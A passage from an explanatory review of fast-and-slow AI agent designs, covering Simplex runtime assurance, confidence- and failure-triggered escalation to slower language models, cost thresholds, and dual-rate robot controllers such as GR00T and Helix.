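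If the simple controller takes over anywhere inside R, the system stays inside R. The decision module must switch to the simple controller whenever the complex controller outputs a command u for which f(s, u) is outside R.

Their example is a ground rover whose simple controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. A rover at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so with an obstacle at distance d

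R = {(d, v) : v²/(2a) < d}.

A rover moving at 4 metres per second checks its commands every tenth of a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it needs 16/4 = 4 metres to stop.

| Distance now | Proposed command | Distance after 0.1 s | Stopping distance then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 m | Speed up by 2 m/s² | 4.09 m | 4.41 m | Brake |
| 4.50 m | Keep the same speed | 4.10 m | 4.00 m | Allow |
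| 4.10 m | Keep the same speed | 3.70 m | 4.00 m | Brake |

In the last row, the module switches while the rover is still inside the region, and the rover stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the module had switched only after the rover left the region, the rover would have hit the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second. The first two rows have the same starting state but different decisions because the module checks the command as well as the state.

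The usual agent design, like the refund agent's, runs the simple component by default and calls the complex one when something looks doubtful. Simplex runs the complex component by default and falls back on the simple one, which is also fast, so the fallback causes no delay when it is needed. A reasoning model is a poor fallback of this kind because it is slow and nobody has verified it. An agent could still use both ideas at once. The refund agent can hold the money and pass the case to staff at any point before the payment goes out, which is its equivalent of braking. A rule could therefore block certain payments however confident either model is, as the shop's $100 limit already does.

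Control also has to return to the complex controller, which never happens in the traditional design. Phan and colleagues return it only under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away, for instance when a simulation shows that no new switch will occur within a set number of steps. Otherwise control could switch back and forth repeatedly at the boundary. An agent gate could likewise require more confidence to switch from the slow model to the fast policy than to stay with the fast policy.

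Phan and colleagues also tested how a neural controller should learn when a simpler controller overrides it, using a pendulum-balancing task. In one version, the system replaced each unrecoverable command with the simple controller's safe one and trained the network on that. In the other, it penalized the network for the unrecoverable command and ended the attempt safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the networks trained on safe replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. A designer who trains a fast policy only on a slow model's corrections might see a similar result, since the policy never learns what was wrong with its own choices.

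### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Engineers now call this wider family of designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the complex component was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system added to the jets in 2014, detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

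The Boeing 777 uses two flight controllers. According to Sha, the normal one is sophisticated and specific to the aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the older laws can handle.

Runtime assurance appeals to engineers who want to use neural networks, because they need to verify only the monitor and the backup. Verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the main controller changes. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the physics. If a wet floor reduced the rover's braking to 1.8 metres per second squared, it would need 4.4 metres to stop, and the rule in the table would let it crash.

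The hardest part is describing the recoverable region, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the constraint on any safe switching rule. If the region is too small, the backup interrupts needlessly, and if it is too large, the backup takes over too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) widens the check to whether a car can still complete its mission, including reaching checkpoints within its remaining budget. Software agents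 need this kind of check because their failures rarely involve collisions.

### Language models as planners

In 2022, robotics researchers began to use language models as the deliberator. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), the system adds text to the language model's prompt as the robot works, such as whether its last action succeeded, and the model chooses what to do next. In *DoReMi* (2023), the language model also writes conditions that must hold during each step, and a second model checks camera images against them while the robot moves. If the robot drops a box halfway across a room, this check can prompt a new plan at once, whereas a check at the end of the step would find the loss only after the robot had crossed the room empty-handed.

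The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026) describes how language models have since taken on lower levels of robot control. At first they chose among the robot's existing skills. Then they wrote programs that other software used to compute movements. In 2026 evaluations, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 sent low-level commands directly to robots, though they remain weaker at handling objects than at other tasks. The software around the model still fills the role of Gat's sequencer. It checks the evidence against the current subgoal, then calls the model again to continue, retry, replan, ask for help or stop. Other robots run their slow part at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has failed.

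*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that calls its slow model only after a failure. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the description of a task and lists the objects, their starting state and the goal. A script turns the list into a formal planning problem, and a conventional planning program searches for a solution. If it finds none, a larger model, GPT-4o, reads the error report and repairs the problem, and the program searches again. For example, the small model might omit the fact that a running microwave has its door closed. The program would then report that the goal is unreachable, and GPT-4o could infer the missing fact.

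| Share of tasks solved | Classical planning puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan itself | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o writes the formal problem, the planner solves it | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX with the small model only | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| DUPLEX with GPT-4o after failures | 97.5% | 83.5% |

The small model beat GPT-4o because it had a much easier job, and the planning program did the reasoning. On six of the eight kinds of puzzle, the small model alone solved every task, so GPT-4o improved results only on the other two.

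If the gate opened exactly when the small model failed, it sent about 16 per cent of the puzzles to GPT-4o, which solved 85 per cent of them. A random 16 per cent would have included only about one in six of the failures, and success would have risen to roughly 86 per cent instead of 97.5. On household tasks, the same assumption implies that 49 per cent were escalated and two thirds of those were solved, so calling the slow model only when needed avoids a much smaller share of calls than it does on the puzzles.

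Hua and colleagues measured success but not delay or cost, and they acknowledge that the repair loop may be too slow for real-time control. They checked the plans in software rather than on a robot, so a failed plan did no damage. The trigger also misses errors that leave the problem solvable. If someone asks for an apple on the plate and the small model records a bowl instead, the planner still finds a valid plan and the trigger does not fire.

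## The case for calling the slow model only when needed

Calling a slow model costs money and time, and the call pays for itself only if it leads to a better action. Supporters of a gate conclude that an agent should run its fast policy by default and call the slow model only when the expected improvement is worth more than the call. Two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, gave this idea a theoretical basis in 1991 under the name rational metareasoning. They treated each computation as an action with its own benefit and cost. The value of a computation is

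value = expected worth of the action chosen after computing − expected worth of the action chosen now − cost of computing

and an agent should compute only while the value is positive. The expected value of control makes a similar comparison for mental effort.

A computation that can't change an agent's choice has no benefit. Suppose a refund agent will ask a customer for a photo of a damaged kettle regardless of whether it is cracked or only scratched. Working out which is more likely would be a waste, even if the question is hard. The agent can't know in advance exactly how useful more thinking would be, so it needs a quick estimate, for example from experience with similar cases.

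### Where to set the threshold

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a quantitative version of this principle for recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. If each refusal carries a fixed penalty smaller than the penalty for an error, the best system refuses whenever the probability of its leading answer falls below a threshold set by the ratio of the two penalties.

In an agent, the refused decision goes to the slow model, which also makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the fast policy is right and q the probability that the slow model would be. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of a call, including the money value of the delay. Acting on the fast policy's choice then costs (1 − p)L on average, and escalating costs (1 − q)L + c. Escalation is the cheaper option when

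(q − p)L > c, which is the same as p < q − c/L.

If the slow model were always right, q would be 1 and the threshold would be Chow's, 1 − c/L. Now suppose the slow model is right 97 per cent of the time and a call costs 5 cents.

| Cost of an error (L) | c/L | Escalate when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.0025 | 0.9675 |
| $2 | 0.025 | 0.945 |
| $0.20 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| $0.05 | 1 | never |

With these figures, the refund agent's single threshold of 0.90 is right only for errors that cost about 71 cents. The agent escalates too often when an error would cost less than that, and too rarely when it would cost more.

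Estimating q takes as much care as estimating p. It should measure how often the slow model is right on the decisions that would reach it, which are harder than average. If the slow model is right on only 80 per cent of them, the threshold for a $2 error falls from 0.945 to 0.775. When the fast policy is unsure because the outcome depends on chance, and not because it lacks knowledge, q is no higher than p, and calling the slow model is a waste however much an error would cost.

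The saving can be large when hard decisions are rare and easy to recognise. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and each error costs $2. The fast policy is right 99 per cent of the time on 85 of them and 50 per cent of the time on the other 15, while the slow model is right 97 per cent of the time on all 100.

| Who decides | Expected cost of errors and calls |
|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | $16.70 |
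| Slow model alone | $11.00 |
| Slow model on a random 15, fast policy on the rest | $15.85 |
| Slow model on the 15 hard ones, fast policy on the rest | $3.35 |

The gate does better here than either model alone. It avoids 85 calls to the slow model and leaves routine decisions to the fast policy, which makes them slightly better. These figures assume that the gate identifies the 15 hard decisions perfectly and that an error on one decision doesn't make the next one harder. In a closed loop it often does, so L has to include the damage to later steps, which is difficult to estimate.

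### A gate that weighs gain against cost

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", applies this comparison more directly than most systems. Bergamaschi Ganapini and Campbell (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, proposed an architecture in which fast solvers answer from past experience and a separate module decides whether to bring in a slow solver that reasons or searches. The researchers call this module metacognitive, meaning that it monitors the system's own thinking. Later work by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, specifies what the module does with each move that the fast solver proposes:

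1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's confidence in this move or the share of its past moves that broke no rule, whichever is lower.
2. If trust is above a risk-aversion setting, and the path so far has earned about as much reward as usual, it accepts the move.
3. Otherwise, it estimates the cost of the slow solver as its expected running time divided by the time left. If there isn't enough time, it accepts the move.
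4. If there is enough time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in reward exceeds the cost. Occasionally it chooses at random instead, to keep learning about both solvers.

The quick check in the second step keeps the monitoring from using up what the gate saves. The module also learns from hindsight. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, after every 25 paths it rebuilds the most recent fifth with the slow solver alone, starting each from the fast solver's first move. If the rebuilt paths are better, the module calls the slow solver more readily from then on.

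The SOFAI experiments used grids with hidden penalties. The agent lost 4 points per move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver chose the move with the best past results. The slow solver simulated human deliberation, building up preferences between moves step by step. Results were averaged over 500 paths on each of 10 grids.

| | Reward | Moves per path | Time per path |
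|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −622 | 21.6 | 26 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −156 | 16.3 | 100 ms |

SOFAI was slower than the fast solver alone and found longer paths than the slow solver, according to the table in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, although the paper claims that SOFAI beat both on all three measures. SOFAI beat the slow solver on every measure when the researchers made the fast solver pick a random move a quarter of the time, which stopped it from getting trapped in loops. Results varied widely from path to path in all these tests.

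Two other findings match the formula's predictions. As the fast solver gained experience, its accuracy rose and SOFAI escalated less. After about 150 paths, the fast solver was making most of the moves. A higher risk-aversion setting makes broken constraints count for more. Raising it from its minimum to its maximum increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22 to 34 per cent and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path.

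A second test, on classical planning puzzles, shows that the component labelled "slow" can be the faster one. The fast component was a language model that took 2.2 seconds per puzzle, while LPG, one of the two "slow" planning programs, took 0.7 seconds and solved every puzzle. Putting the language model before LPG raised the average time to 2.4 seconds, but also raised the share of plans that were as short as possible from 46 to 76 per cent. The other program averaged 17 seconds and often ran out of time. Pairing it with the language model cut the average to 8.7 seconds and solved 84 per cent of the puzzles, up from 76 for the program alone. Designers should time both components before deciding which one is the backup.

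### Signs of trouble as triggers

SOFAI can compare the gain from slow reasoning with the resources it uses because its grid gives every move a numerical reward. Most language-model agents have no such score, so their designers rely on signs that something is going wrong.

An influential early example is SwiftSage, which Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SwiftSage*, built for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. An agent might have to boil a substance, grow a plant or find out whether an object conducts electricity, moving between places such as a kitchen, a greenhouse and a foundry. The fast policy, Swift, is a language model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 62,000 actions from a program that solves the tasks perfectly. The slow model was GPT-4, and any of four triggers could open the gate:

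- The agent has earned no reward for five steps.
- Swift proposes an action that is impossible in the current situation.
- Swift proposes a critical action, such as submitting the result of an experiment, where one mistake can end the run.
- The last action produced an unexpected result, such as a stove that doesn't work.

Only the trigger for critical actions depends on the stakes. The others detect a drop in p, two of them only after the agent has wasted at least one step.

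Each escalation uses two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 identifies the objects needed, the subgoals, which subgoals the agent has completed and what has gone wrong. In the second, it turns the next subgoal into a list of usually about five actions, which the agent stores in a buffer and carries out one by one. Swift takes over again when the buffer is empty or when two actions in a row fail. Partly because of the buffer, SwiftSage used 757 GPT-4 tokens per action, compared with 1,856 to 2,983 for three agents that called GPT-4 at every step.

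Lin and colleagues also ran SwiftSage with GPT-3.5, a weaker slow model. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress.

| | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift alone | 78.7 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 49.2 |
| Swift with GPT-3.5 | 72.8 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Swift with GPT-4 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 84.7 |

On short tasks, escalating to GPT-3.5 lowered the score. In the formula, q was below p, so each call made things worse even before counting its cost. Both versions used the same triggers, so a gate that works with one slow model may do harm with another.

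The three agents that called GPT-4 at every step scored between 34 and 45, less than Swift alone. That comparison favours SwiftSage, because Swift had trained on thousands of solutions to the same kinds of task, while the GPT-4 agents saw only one or two worked examples. None of the comparison agents called GPT-4 at random steps, so the scores don't separate the value of the triggers from the value of using GPT-4 at all.

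Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, rebuilt SwiftSage with a much smaller slow model of 7 billion parameters. Their version scored 51.7, which isn't comparable with the 2023 results. They then added two safeguards. One checks every proposed action against the list of currently possible actions, repairs small mismatches and discards actions with larger ones. The other detects loops and repeated observations, then prompts the slow model for a short list of corrections, at most three times per episode (one attempt at a task).

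The safeguards raised the score to 64.3 and cut slow-model calls from 24.6 to 15.7 per episode. Most of the benefit probably came from the check on actions, which dropped about 20 proposals per episode, whereas the agent asked for corrections only 1.35 times. Many of the original escalations used a language model to fix errors that a simple lookup could catch. When the researchers allowed six requests for corrections instead of three, the score fell to 53.0, almost its original level. They suggest that too many corrections interrupt runs that were going well. Adding a memory of earlier episodes raised the score only slightly, to 64.6, and reduced slow-model calls to 14.1.

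If a program can check the answer, the fast policy can also try again before the agent calls the slow model. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of SOFAI for language models that does this when colouring the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a colour, and when repairing faulty programs. A checker lists the links that break the colouring rule, or a test that the program fails, and the fast model tries again with that feedback. The reasoning model takes over only if the fast model runs out of attempts or stops improving.

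Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts. With up to 15 attempts, the fast model solved more problems in both domains than the reasoning model did alone. Both models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, so the result may not hold for stronger reasoning models. Khandelwal and colleagues also say in one sentence that the reasoning model was faster on average, and in another that it was much slower. The refund agent couldn't use this method for its hardest decisions because no program can check them.

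### Gating on progress

*ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) replaces SwiftSage's four triggers with a single progress score. It uses one language model for both the fast and slow processes, which differ in what the model has to do. After each step, the model rates the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Every three steps, the fast process makes small revisions to the agent's written instructions. If five ratings in a row fall below 4, the slow process looks for the cause of the failure and writes a plan with up to three subgoals. For the next five steps the agent follows the plan without further revisions, since the fast process would otherwise react to low scores left over from the failed approach.

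Kadu and Krishnan give an example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The agent has to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It tries repeatedly to heat the tomato on the stove, and its ratings are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The slow process concludes that heating in ALFWorld requires a microwave, and the agent then finishes the task in six more steps. (The example shows four low ratings before the slow process starts, although the rule requires five.)

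| Success on 134 ALFWorld tasks | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither process | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Slow process only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Fast process only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both, with the gate | 88.1% | 75.4% |

With GPT-5, the two processes together added 41.8 percentage points, more than the 29.8 they added separately. About 15 per cent of steps go to the slow process. That figure probably includes the steps that carry out its plans, because the rule can call the slow process at most twice in a 15-step episode. Changing the thresholds had little effect on the results. The lowest success rate, 84.3 per cent, came from a gate that opened after only three low ratings.

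ReflexGrad is stronger evidence for timing the slow process well than for saving money, because the model rates every step and a 15-step episode takes about 75 model calls. Kadu and Krishnan compared ReflexGrad with versions that lacked one process, but not with one that started the slow process at random moments. Using one model for both processes also limits how far q can exceed p. In a typical run, the smaller model failed 33 tasks, 21 of them because it didn't know which appliance to use, and thinking longer couldn't tell it.

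### Confidence as the trigger

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), short for "reason, defer, act", is the most direct test of a confidence gate with two different models. It pairs a cheap language model with a more capable one that costs about ten times as much per token, and it compares the gate with random escalation.

1. The small model writes out its reasoning about the situation.
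2. It then chooses one command from the list of those available.
3. The gate calculates the small model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of that command.
4. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch, and the agent carries out its choice instead.

The most successful measure of uncertainty, which the researchers call perplexity, is the average of −log p over the command's tokens. A command whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.34, and one whose tokens all had 0.99 scores 0.01. The researchers ignore the reasoning tokens because uncertainty there was a poorer guide to the quality of the step. Even for the command, perplexity was only modestly good at separating good steps from bad, with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

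To set the threshold, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone through 100 practice episodes, a total of 2,411 steps. They chose a budget of five large-model calls per episode, tried every observed uncertainty value as a threshold, and kept the one that came closest to the budget. This reverses Chow's rule, because the designer chooses the number of escalations and derives the threshold from it, without estimating q or L. Calibration requires no large-model calls, and nobody has to decide which practice steps were right.

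However, the method assumes that the small model's uncertainty won't change once the large model starts to intervene. On the ALFWorld test it did, and the agent made 3.6 calls per episode instead of five, probably because the large model's actions led to situations that were easier for the small model. The researchers suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with both models running.

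They tested several pairs of models on 400 ALFWorld episodes and 200 episodes of MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. An episode failed if the agent didn't finish within 50 steps. The table shows results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, but the comparison depends mainly on the gap in ability between the two models.

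| | ALFWorld success | GPT-5.2 calls | Total cost | MiniGrid success | GPT-5.2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.683 | 0 | $9.22 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Random escalation | 0.770 | 1,487 | $14.15 | 0.930 | 892 |
| ReDAct | 0.808 | 1,447 | $16.25 | 0.950 | 697 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.783 | 9,898 | about $45 | 0.990 | 3,820 |

On ALFWorld, the pair matched GPT-5.2's success rate with about 15 per cent as many calls and a little over a third of the cost. Its small lead is within the margin of error. Almost half of the pair's $16.25 went on the small model, which runs at every step, so the small model's price limits the saving. With Llama 3.3 70B in that role, the small model alone cost $29.24 and the pair cost $30.76, only about a third less than GPT-5.2 alone.

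On MiniGrid, the pair closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the two models with 18 per cent of the calls, but it failed in 5 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5.2. Whether that is acceptable depends on L, the cost of a failure. On ALFWorld, the pair saved about 7 cents per episode. If the saving on MiniGrid were similar, the four extra failures per hundred episodes would outweigh it if each cost more than about $1.80.

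Slow calls have also become cheap enough to weaken the case for withholding them. A GPT-5.2 call in the ALFWorld test cost about 0.6 cents. If an error costs 60 cents, c/L is 0.01, so escalating saves money on average whenever the slow model is more than one percentage point more likely to be right than the fast policy. The best threshold then sends nearly every uncertain decision to the slow model, and the remaining reason for a gate is mostly to avoid delay.

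### What the gate adds over chance

Calling the larger model at random produced about 70 per cent of ReDAct's gain on ALFWorld and 79 per cent on MiniGrid. A critic could conclude that the small model's uncertainty hardly matters, and that any agent improves if it occasionally calls a better model.

Random escalation does well here because the small model made so many mistakes. GPT-5.2 judged the practice steps and marked 856 of the 2,411 as unhelpful, for example because the agent was going in circles. A call at a random moment so had a more than one in three chance of replacing a bad step, and a single good action can sometimes break a loop.

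The gate still led to more successes than random escalation on MiniGrid, with 22 per cent fewer calls. On ALFWorld, it produced about 15 more successes in 400 episodes with almost the same number of calls. That difference is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. But perplexity also beat random escalation when other large models replaced GPT-5.2, by 0.790 to 0.760 on ALFWorld and 0.940 to 0.900 on MiniGrid.

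On ALFWorld, the gate cost $2.10 more than random escalation because the small model became most uncertain late in failing episodes, when the record that the large model has to read is longest. The gate also achieved a higher success rate than random escalation. Each extra success cost about 14 cents, the same as each success that random escalation added over the small model alone. Escalating more steps at random would have cost more, and escalating every step would have yielded a success rate of 0.783.

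A gate needs a reasonably competent fast policy. With Llama 4 Maverick, which did poorly on MiniGrid, uncertainty was a poor indicator of when to call the slow model, and the calls were spread fairly evenly over the episode, much as random calls would be. Calling the slow model still doubled the success rate, but the pair had a worse balance of success and cost than the other combinations.

A gate's potential advantage over random escalation grows as mistakes become rarer. If 36 per cent of steps are wrong, even a perfect gate's calls are only 2.8 times as likely as random calls to land on a mistake. If 5 per cent are wrong, they are 20 times as likely. The DUPLEX robot planner had a larger margin over random escalation on its puzzles, where failures were rarer and the planning program detected most of them. An agent that has only the fast policy's confidence to decide when to escalate loses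 this advantage if the policy is as confident in its rare mistakes as in its correct decisions.

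## The case for running the slow model all the time

A gate triggered by failed actions instead of low confidence calls the slow model only after something has gone wrong. The delay does little harm if the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. But a robot's surroundings, a live conversation or a fast game keep changing, so some designers leave out the gate and run the slow model continuously beside the fast policy, which acts on the slow model's latest output.

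One argument for running the slow model all the time is that it can respond to problems sooner. Let R be the time the slow model takes to answer, and D the time between the start of a problem and the trigger that reports it. With a gate, the slow model starts only when the trigger fires, so its answer arrives D + R after the problem starts. Without a gate, the slow model starts a new run as soon as the last one ends. A problem that begins during one run is first included in the input to the next, so the answer arrives between R and 2R after the problem starts, or 1.5R on average. Running all the time is therefore quicker on average when D is more than half of R. To match that average, a trigger must fire within 50 milliseconds if the slow model takes a tenth of a second, and within 15 seconds if it takes 30 seconds.

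A slow model that runs all the time can also find problems before they would set off a trigger, such as a move that looks safe now but leads to a dead end three steps later. However, the fast policy may make the mistake before the slow model finishes, as in the parallel theories of human thinking.

### Two speeds in one robot

Robots are the clearest example. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Large ones can follow a wide range of instructions, but they are slow. According to *OpenHelix* (2025), a survey of these systems, Google's RT-2 produced one to three actions per second with 55 billion parameters and about five with 5 billion, while a small conventional policy produced about 50. The dual-rate design uses a large network that updates a few times a second and a smaller one that controls the motors.

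NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a model of this kind for humanoid robots, with 2.2 billion parameters in total. It works as follows.

1. The slow model, a language model that also accepts images, has 1.34 billion parameters. Ten times a second, it processes the instruction and the camera image, which an encoder has reduced to 64 tokens.
2. It writes no text. The system copies the numbers from the network's 12th layer and passes them to the fast policy. Such internal numbers, which have no fixed meaning in words, are called a latent representation.
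3. The fast policy starts with 16 random motor commands and refines them in four passes, using the latent numbers and the current positions of the robot's joints.
4. The robot carries out the commands at a rate of 120 per second.

Sixteen commands last 133 milliseconds and take 63.9 milliseconds to compute, so the next batch can be ready before the robot runs out of commands. NVIDIA found that using the output of the 12th layer instead of the final layer made computation faster and raised the success rate.

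*Helix* describes a humanoid robot model, released by the company Figure in 2025, with a wider speed gap between its two parts. The slow model compresses everything relevant to the task into a single vector and writes it to shared memory. Every 5 milliseconds, the fast policy reads the newest camera image and the current vector, then outputs positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It reuses each vector for 22 to 29 control cycles before the slow model overwrites it. When the robot is told to "pick up the desert item", the slow model links the phrase to a toy cactus, and the fast policy adjusts the hand if the cactus moves. If the slow model is late, the fast policy keeps using the old vector.

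| | Parameters | Outputs per second | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1, slow model | 1.34 billion | 10 | Latent numbers for the image and instruction |
| GR00T N1, fast policy | about 0.86 billion | 120 | Motor commands |
| Helix, slow model | 7 billion | 7–9 | One latent vector |
| Helix, fast policy | 80 million | 200 | Upper-body positions |
| Helix 02, added lowest layer | 10 million | 1,000 | Commands to the actuators |

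The vector is always somewhat out of date. If the slow model takes about 125 milliseconds per run, the image used to compute the vector is between 125 and 250 milliseconds old while the fast policy is using it. Figure accounted for this in training by offsetting the two parts' inputs in time to match the delay on the real robot. It also trained both parts together, so errors in the robot's movement were used to adjust the slow model as well as the fast policy. This makes the slow model's output easier for the fast policy to use than in most language-model agents, where the fast policy never trained on the slow model's messages. But a designer can't replace the slow model without retraining the pair.

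These robots are weaker evidence for running a reasoning model continuously than they may seem, because their slow model doesn't deliberate the way GPT-5.2 does for an agent in a household task. It interprets the scene in a single forward pass that takes about a tenth of a second. Figure's account also includes no success rates or comparison with a version that runs the slow model only on demand.

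The 2026 models add layers at both ends. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network below the fast policy, which keeps the robot balanced and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The fast policy now sets targets for the whole body, and the new layer turns each target into about five rounds of actuator commands. One of these robots unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help. The arrangement resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, but those could still move sensibly without their planner, whereas Helix's fast policy depends on the latent vector to specify the task.

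NVIDIA has given the slow part more reasoning to do. In GR00T N1.7, released in April, a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model breaks a task into subtasks and a 32-layer network produces the movements (NVIDIA, 2026). *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced its successor, GR00T 2, in November. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that GR00T 2 predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions, while a separate reasoning model above it plans the task and checks the result. In a test with three kinds of toy, the robot assembled each kind correctly 97 or 98 times out of 100. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs a reasoning model with an action model.

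The general-purpose models that can now control robots directly are much slower. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on a set of robot tasks called RoboLab-120 and took 18.56 seconds per inference. The Turbo version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds to predict an action, so it could make about 150 predictions in the time GPT-6 Astra takes for one inference.

### Talking and cooking while thinking

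Konstantina Christakopoulou, Shibl Mourad and Maja Matarić applied the idea to conversation in 2024 with Talker-Reasoner, which they tried out as a sleep coach. The Talker replies to the user immediately. The Reasoner plans, uses tools and stores its conclusions about the user in a shared memory. The Talker reads that memory before replying, so its replies may rely on conclusions that are a few turns old.

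DPT-Agent applies the design to a task where even a short pause is expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, built it for a hard version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The game advances every quarter of a second, beef burns if nobody collects it, and missed orders lose points. The fast policy is a finite-state machine, a set of hand-written situations with rules for moving between them, and it chooses actions such as preparing an ingredient or serving a dish. Meanwhile, the language model does three jobs:

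- It infers the partner's habits and plans from what they have done so far.
- It uses those inferences and the score to revise a written guideline for its own play.
- It turns the guideline into short pieces of code that change the state machine's rules.

When no new code arrives, the state machine keeps cooking under the old rules. Zhang and colleagues compared DPT-Agent with two common designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates reasoning with action, and Reflexion also writes reflections on its mistakes. In the first test, each partner was a simple program that did one job.

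| Average score | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner inference | DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | −43.0 | −42.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 39.2 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| Average of 17 models | 11.8 | 15.5 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

The models that reason longest gained the most, because work in the kitchen no longer stopped while they reasoned. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, gained almost nothing. Inferring the partner's intentions added little on average and lowered some models' scores.

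A second test paired the agents with university students and produced 68 valid sets of games. This time all four designs used the state machine and GPT-4o mini, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the slow model did in the background. DPT-Agent clearly outscored ReAct on one map, 160.6 to 115.0. On the other it led 111.5 to 99.0, a gap close to the margin of error.

Much of DPT-Agent's performance comes from its state machine. When Zhang and colleagues had language models play without the state machine, every one scored lower than the state machine did by itself. They also acknowledge that with some models, DPT-Agent doesn't beat the state machine alone, so the game would have gone as well with the slow model switched off.

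### Reading unfinished reasoning

In most of these systems, the fast policy can use the slow model's work only after the slow model has finished. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes this wait in an agent called AgileThinker. A planning thread reasons without interruption about the situation as it was when the reasoning began. Near the end of each game step, a reactive thread reads the latest situation and whatever reasoning the planning thread has produced so far, then chooses an action. It is instructed to treat that reasoning as a strategic reference that may be out of date.

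In the game Snake, for example, the player steers a growing snake towards food and dies on hitting a wall or its own body. A fast model alone went for the nearest food and was trapped three moves later. A reasoning model alone worked out that the nearest food was a trap, but it was still analysing a position two steps old while the snake kept moving in its default direction. AgileThinker's reactive thread read the unfinished reasoning about the trap and steered towards safer food.

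Wen and colleagues tested this in Snake, in Overcooked and in Freeway, where the player crosses a road with moving cars. They measured time in tokens, so the game moved on after a set number of tokens whether or not the agent had answered. The fast model was DeepSeek-V3 and the slow one was DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

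| Tokens per game step | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

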